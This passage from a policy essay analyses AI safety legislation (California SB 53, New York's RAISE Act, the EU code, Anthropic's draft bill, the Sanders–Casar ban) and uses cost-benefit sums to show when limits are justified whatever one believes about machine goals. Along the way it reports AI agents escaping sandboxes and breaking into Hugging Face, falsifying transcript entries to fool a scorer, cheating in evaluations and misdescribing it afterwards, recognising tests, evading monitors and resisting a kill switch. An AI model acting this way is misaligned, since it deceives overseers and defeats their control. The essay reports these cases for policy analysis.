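California has tried to legislate for AI systems that get around their limits. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with the most computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Much of the Act depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is conduct without meaningful human supervision that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Another is a model's "evading the control of its frontier developer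 or user".

New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The first version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, treated a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a possible safety incident. An official could have applied that phrase by comparing the user's requests with the model's actions. The final Act follows California's approach much more closely.

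The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it. Its safety chapter describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An inspector can test all three abilities. The chapter also lists tendencies that developers must consider when they look for sources of serious risk. The list mixes terms anyone could check with terms taken from the dispute about goals.

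| Term | Facts that would satisfy it | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct that would be theft by a human (California) | Money left an account without the owner's consent | Theft requires intent, and the Act does not say what the imagined human intended |
| Evading control (California) | The developer sent a stop command or blocked a connection, and the system kept running or got past the block | Whether an accidental escape counts |
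| Deceptive techniques (California) | The agent's record shows one action and an independent log shows another | Whether deception requires an aim to mislead |
| Misalignment with human intent (EU) | The instructions and the agent's actions differ | What a vague instruction meant |
| "Lawlessness" (EU) | The agent did something that would breach a legal duty if a person in its position did it | Which duties apply in an unclear area of law |
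| "Power-seeking" (EU) | The agent collected money, access or credentials that its task did not require | Whether it sought them as part of a wider aim |
| "Goal-pursuing" (EU) | The agent carried on after its user cancelled the task | Almost everything, if the term means more than this |

California's comparison with a human resembles the one in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, but SB 53 does not rule out questions about the imagined human's state of mind, as the UK Act does. The crimes SB 53 names depend heavily on the answers. A killing without malice may not be murder, and taking something by mistake is not theft. An interpretationist might infer intent from the agent's conduct, as courts do with people, while a defender of the role-play view would say there is none to infer. The legislature could avoid this argument by listing results instead, such as a death or an unauthorised transfer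 of money. The code's definition of lawlessness is better in this respect because it uses an objective test of whether the model acted "without reasonable regard to legal duties that would be imposed on similarly situated persons".

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how high California's threshold for a reportable incident is. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody has reported a loss approaching a billion dollars. The clause most likely to make the break-in reportable covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". It applies only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

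ExploitGym tested attacks on assigned programs, not on OpenAI's own controls, so the exception for evaluations should not apply. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. A lawyer for the state would call that a deceptive technique. OpenAI's lawyer could answer that the falsified entries were small experiments, and that the agents hoped to fool an automatic scorer, not the company. The state wins this point if "deceptive" refers to a false record, but if it refers to an aim of misleading the developer, the court has to determine what the agents were aiming at. Defining a deceptive technique as "producing a false record of the model's actions" would make that unnecessary.

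### When the test differs from real use

All these definitions depend on observing what a system does, and for the most serious risks that has to happen before the system reaches the public. However, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Cohen raised this problem about agents that have something to hide, but it does not require a hidden goal. On the role-play view, a prompt that reads like a test may call up a more careful character than one that reads like office work.

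Models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge which of the two a transcript came from. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline 0.92. In April 2026 AISI reported putting an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI and one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra figures, and OpenAI lists the same limitation for its own tests.

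A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose an agent leaves its scope in a share $p$ of real orders, recognises a test with probability $r$, and always behaves well when it does. Tests will then show a rate of

$$q = (1 - r)\,p$$

If a vendor runs 1,000 test orders and sees no violation, it can be about 95% confident that $q$ is below 0.3%. With 50,000 orders a month, that would mean fewer than 150 violations. But if the agent recognises nine tests in ten, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or 1,500 violations a month. The vendor cannot correct for this without knowing $r$, which it cannot measure directly. It can count the runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test, but not those in which the agent recognised a test without mentioning it.

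A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An agent that believes real companies are simulated may attack them more freely than it would if it knew they were real. AISI's 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to what Astra would do outside a simulation, though the institute considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing there.

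Asking the model afterwards does not solve the problem. When AISI questioned models that had cheated in its cyber evaluations, they often described the forbidden action as allowed, and The Decoder reports that the models called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases. Some of these answers may reflect a sincere misunderstanding of the rules, but an investigator who relied on them would still be wrong about what had happened.

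Longer observation can reveal behaviour that a short review misses. Before using its Mythos Preview model more widely inside the company, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it does what people want. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release remains necessary but cannot be the main form of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them while they work and renewing their authorisation regularly.

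### Limits on access

A limit on what an agent can reach does not depend on the agent behaving well, in a test or elsewhere. If the company's bank holds only $3,000 in the purchasing agent's account, the agent cannot spend $4,000, whatever goals it may have. People who disagree about machine goals can rely equally on such a limit, provided it works.

Sandboxes, isolated computers that restrict what a program can do and reach, did not contain the agents at OpenAI. The agents got out through a service that OpenAI had left available so that they could install software. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown weaknesses. The company has since isolated its research systems more strictly and restricted internet access to try to keep one breach from giving access to the rest.

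More recent evidence suggests that such barriers can stop working from one model to the next. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with professional help and deliberately gave no planned way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

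AISI cautioned that no human defenders were watching, the models ran without their usual safeguards, one important protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, a rule on access should require a developer to retest its barriers with each more capable model, because a barrier's strength depends on what the agent can do.

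The strength of some barriers depends less on the agent's skill. A company that keeps its payroll system on a separate network, and never gives the purchasing agent a password for it, has fewer points of access to protect than one that connects the two and relies on software to block the agent. A spending cap that the bank enforces is harder to get around than one in the agent's own settings. Such limits also make the agent less useful, since an agent with no internet access cannot compare chairs online.

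### Monitoring and reporting

Monitoring is the next protection when a barrier fails. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged dangerous plans, but it had not switched it on for the ExploitGym runs. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done, and the next incident may look different. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

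A monitor can use an agent's written reasoning without assuming that the agent has a mind, because it needs only a statistical link between what the agent writes and what it does next. Someone who holds the role-play view can accept that a character who writes about stealing credentials is more likely to steal some. The link may weaken, however. OpenAI found that models in the Astra class could evade its monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when researchers instructed them to try. The falsified entries in the Hugging Face transcripts are another reason to keep a second record that the agent cannot change, such as the card statement in the purchasing agent's case. A law could require such a record and set a maximum time between an alert and a shutdown.

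Reporting duties let people outside the company learn from a failure, provided that somebody inside recognises it. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, and the EU code allows five days after a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach. Events at OpenAI show how uncertain that starting point can be. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance, and they allowed the tests to resume. A company can therefore have the relevant facts for weeks before anyone responsible for reporting discovers an incident.

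Reports also need to be backed by enough data for others to check them. After its own incidents, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four known cases again and no others as serious. The search was thorough, but the company relied on its own model to look for that model's misconduct. OpenAI set a better precedent by letting outside investigators see unredacted transcripts, although it invited them and chose the dates. A statute could give a regulator the right to send investigators and let them choose the dates.

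The duty to report could depend only on whether an agent reached a system outside its written scope. That would bring in many trivial reports, since AISI found cheating in every cyber evaluation it examined. Limiting the duty to agents that get out of the developer's test environment would remove most of them. The narrower duty would still have covered the internet access that OpenAI's team noticed in late May, six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

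## Which policy choices still depend on whether AI has goals?

Legislators who disagree about why agents get out of test environments can still vote for a duty to report every escape. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), described how people settle on a rule without agreeing on the theory behind it. In one of his examples, some people support a law protecting endangered species because they believe people have duties to nature, while others support it because they want stable ecosystems or hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

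### Agreement without a shared reason

Sunstein wrote mostly about judges, who have to decide cases together despite having different convictions and little time. Agreeing on a narrow point lets them decide the case. It also shows respect, because a judge who loses on that point is not told that her deepest beliefs are false.

The argument applies well to AI agents because companies already use them and the dispute over whether they have goals may never end. Legislators can set a spending cap or an expiry date without waiting for an answer.

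Sunstein accepted that judges cannot decide some cases, or cannot decide them well, without more theory. The two legislators who voted for the $3,000 cap could soon face such a case. One feared that the agents might have aims of their own, and her colleague feared that they would misread prices. Suppose the agents make no mistakes for a year and their vendors ask for a cap of $30,000. The colleague agrees, because the agents have shown that they can read prices. The first legislator refuses, because an agent with aims of its own might behave well only while the cap is low.

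### What a limit is worth

A simple calculation shows when this kind of disagreement matters. A limit is worth its cost $C$ if

$$r_0\,e\,H + p\,r_1\,m\,H > C$$

$H$ is the size of the harm, such as the loss if purchasing agents emptied company accounts across a state. Ordinary error or misuse has a chance $e$ of causing that harm in a given year, and the limit removes a share $r_0$ of this risk. The probability that the agents have goals of their own is $p$. If they do, they have a chance $m$ of causing the harm, and the limit removes a share $r_1$ of that risk.

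The figures below are illustrative and are in millions of dollars a year. They assume that $H$ is 1,000, $e$ is 0.02 and $m$ is 0.2.

| Limit | Cost | $r_0$ | $r_1$ | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks enforce a spending cap | 8 | 0.5 | Any | Yes, at any $p$ |
| A person approves each order after checking a price with another supplier | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Only if $p$ exceeds 0.6 |
| A person approves each order after reading the agent's own summary | 40 | 0.5 | 0.125 | Never |
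| The state bans agents that buy unsupervised | 150 | 1 | 1 | Only if $p$ exceeds 0.65 |
| The same ban, but half the risk continues through agents run from other states | 150 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |

The spending cap prevents an expected 10 in losses from ordinary error and misuse (0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000), so its benefits exceed its cost even if agents certainly have no goals. Approval with an outside check prevents the same 10, plus up to 50 more depending on $p$. A legislator who puts $p$ at 0.1 expects it to prevent 15 in losses and votes against it, while one who puts $p$ at 0.9 expects it to prevent 55 and votes for it.

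If reviewers rely on the agent's summary, the benefit that depends on $p$ falls to at most 25, so the total benefit is at most 35. Even a legislator who is certain that agents have goals should reject that rule at a cost of 40. A stronger belief in machine goals therefore doesn't always justify a stricter limit, but it can justify spending the money on a limit that a system with goals could not defeat.

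The same applies to kill switches, which have some support in both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A switch may work well on a program stuck in a loop but badly on one that resists being stopped. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch and got past several fail-safes before someone stopped it by hand. An official who expects more such cases should pay for a switch that cuts the power or the network connection from outside.

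The two legislators who put $p$ at 0.1 and 0.9 would both accept any limit with these values of $r_0$ and $r_1$ that costs less than 15, and reject any that costs more than 55. They need to argue about goals only when the cost is between 15 and 55. A legislature could therefore begin by checking whether a limit passes when $p$ is 0 and whether it fails when $p$ is 1.

Once an inexpensive, uncontroversial limit has reduced the ordinary risk, the case for the next limit depends more on whether AI has goals. Suppose the banks' cap is already in force and has halved the ordinary risk without reducing the risk from agents with goals of their own. Approval with an outside check would then prevent only 5 in ordinary losses, and $p$ would have to exceed 0.7 to justify it.

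People who agreed to adopt a limit can still disagree about how long it should last. If agents improve until $e$ is 0.005, the cap prevents only 2.5 in ordinary losses and costs 8, so the colleague who worried about misread prices would repeal it. A legislator who puts $p$ at 0.5, and thinks the cap stops a quarter of the harm that agents with goals would do, would keep it because she still expects it to prevent 27.5 in losses.

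The philosophical dispute affects these sums only through what each side expects the agents to do. An interpretationist may say that agents almost certainly have goals, mostly harmless ones, and put $p$ at 0.9 and $m$ at 0.02. A representationalist may doubt that they have any but fear the consequences if they do, and put $p$ at 0.09 and $m$ at 0.2. Both get a risk of 0.018. A defender of the role-play view would set $p$ at 0, but can include in $e$ the damage done by a model playing a thief. Someone who thinks machines have no goals should still pay 40 for approval with an outside check if she thinks fraud and error are common enough to push $e$ above 0.08.

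### The two ends of the range

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are near the sceptical end of this debate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades while people and institutions adapted. They consider catastrophe from a misaligned system by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue that a system that followed instructions dangerously literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem to solve during development and use.

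They would also object to the calculation, because they think nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on an AI catastrophe. Policy, in their view, should not rest on such a number. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to know that $p$ is 0.6. It is a weaker objection to checking whether a limit passes at every value of $p$, though that check still requires estimates of $e$ and $H$. Records of past accidents can help estimate $e$, but they help little with $H$ when the feared harm has never happened.

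Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues take the opposite view in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that current training methods can produce agents with goals that no operator specified and that conflict with human interests, such as self-preservation, and that this could lead to an irreversible loss of human control. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof does not justify ignoring a grave danger, and recommend building a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without acting in it. It could also check another agent's proposed actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm.

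Their position does not require much confidence that agents have goals. Suppose $H$ is 100,000 because the harm would be close to permanent, and ordinary error has almost no chance of causing harm on that scale. With $m$ at 0.2 and $r_1$ at 0.25, a limit costing 40 is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds 0.008, so even someone who is 99% sure that agents have no goals would support it. When $H$ is this large, people disagree less about whether machines have goals than about whether the value of $H$ is credible and whether to act on small probabilities that nobody can check.

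The events of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in a test before the company released them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a faulty product. But staff saw early signs and did not understand them, and models that can tell tests from real use make it less certain that minor jobs will expose a dangerous system.

Both sides can support monitoring, incident reports and restrictions on access. They disagree about drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that keeping advanced AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few systems. If they are right, such a limit would make ordinary harm more likely and $r_0$ would be negative. If $r_0$ were −0.25, a limit that costs 40 and prevents a quarter of the harm from agents with goals would be worth adopting only if $p$ exceeded 0.9.

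### Blocking a model before a disaster

The bill that Anthropic has promoted in Congress is near the low end of this scale. Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

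Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would assess developers and their most advanced models. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. If evaluators found an imminent risk of one of these kinds, they would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could order a halt.

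People who assign very different values to $p$ could accept these powers. A legislator concerned only about criminals could support them for the clauses on weapons and cyberattacks, and one who fears that a model will act for itself could support them for the clause on evading control. Blocks would be rare, so most of the cost would come from the evaluations.

The disagreement over whether AI has goals would return when an evaluator had to decide whether a risk was imminent. Suppose a model escapes its test environment in a tenth of runs. One evaluator blames impossible tasks, while another sees a lasting disposition and reports it. In the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, says it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do. Congress could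 spare evaluators this argument by stating how often a model must escape in a specified test before they have to report it. Legislators would then argue about goals only once, when they chose the figure.

A legislator with a high $p$ might accept this bill as a first step and hope that states would add stricter rules. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would make that harder by overriding state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents. People with different reasons for a law can agree on it more easily if it sets a minimum, because nobody has to give up the stricter rule her own reasons support.

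Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on advanced AI in early December, not including Anthropic's draft. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. This is a heavier burden than blocking a few models, since every developer would have to wait, so its supporters need either a higher estimate of ordinary risk or a higher $p$ to justify it.

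### Making superintelligence a crime

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The sponsors' original summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The version they unveiled on 23 September appears narrower in one respect. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition that requires a system to exceed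 human performance across most domains.

Both definitions describe capability, so a developer could not use the belief that machines have no goals as a defence. But nobody can safely test whether a system is able to disempower humanity, so the bill also bans "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the bill defines these as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples. A system that displays any one of them falls under the ban.

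One trait listed in the bill is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, which is also a listed trait. On that reading, the bill would outlaw systems already in use. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), another trait is the ability to deceive humans, which again raises the question of whether deception requires an aim to mislead. The ambiguity matters more here than in a reporting law, because people who recklessly violate the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

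The sponsors offer more than one reason for the ban. In an interview carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Sanders asked whether people want a system that "could act independently of human control". Casar spoke of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", which covers both misuse and machine goals.

The misuse argument supports strict control over who has access to a system, as governments control plutonium. It gives less support to a permanent ban that applies even to a careful developer with a secure facility. A supporter of the ban could answer that thieves may steal the system or that its owner may abuse it. Otherwise, she has to believe that the system might act against its owner or make errors that no owner could contain, and that no future safeguard will be good enough. The temporary pause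 is easier to support without a view on goals, since the new department could lift it when its rules were ready.

A ban's advantage over approval rules and kill switches is that a system nobody has built cannot get around it. But developers in other countries may build the system anyway, and the last row of the table shows that if half the risk remains, no belief about goals makes the ban worth 150. Sanders accepts that the most dangerous forms of AI require an agreement with China, and the bill would make such agreements a goal of US policy. A legislator who shares all of Sanders's fears could therefore still oppose the ban because they think a treaty is unlikely.

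The bill was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes first. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The current bill uses that term once and does not define it. A definition based on how much of the research people still direct would work for legislators whether or not they think AI has goals. They could support the limit because errors may spread faster than anyone can check them, or because each generation of systems might pass its goals to the next.

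### Opposition that has other grounds

Some opponents reject these limits mainly to preserve the benefits they expect from AI. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argued against the Sanders bill, saying that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower prices for families. Its president, Daniel Castro, did not need to claim that AI is safe or lacks goals to make this argument. The Associated Press reports that President Trump resists limits because he considers AI critical to competition with other countries and thinks it drives the stock market. At the United Nations in September, he described AI as a race that the United States was winning against China.

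Trump's position is partly related to the dispute about goals. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes a post in which he called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". He therefore appears to think that $p$ and the benefit of limits are very low, and that the drawbacks of limits are very large. Persuading him that agents have goals might not change his mind, because the race with China would remain.

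His administration has nevertheless imposed one of the harshest limits so far, over misuse. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 model and the related Mythos 5. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that access to Fable 5 returned after nineteen days. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards, raising fears that criminals would use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, in effect claiming that $r_0$ was close to zero, and neither side's argument mentioned the model's goals.

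Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form the Democrats' AI legislation will take. Trump can veto whatever they pass, and some members will share his view of what the country would lose by slowing agents down. With the values in the table, approval with an outside check can prevent at most 60 in expected losses. A senator who thinks slower agents would set the country back by more than that against China will vote against the rule, even if she is certain that agents have goals.
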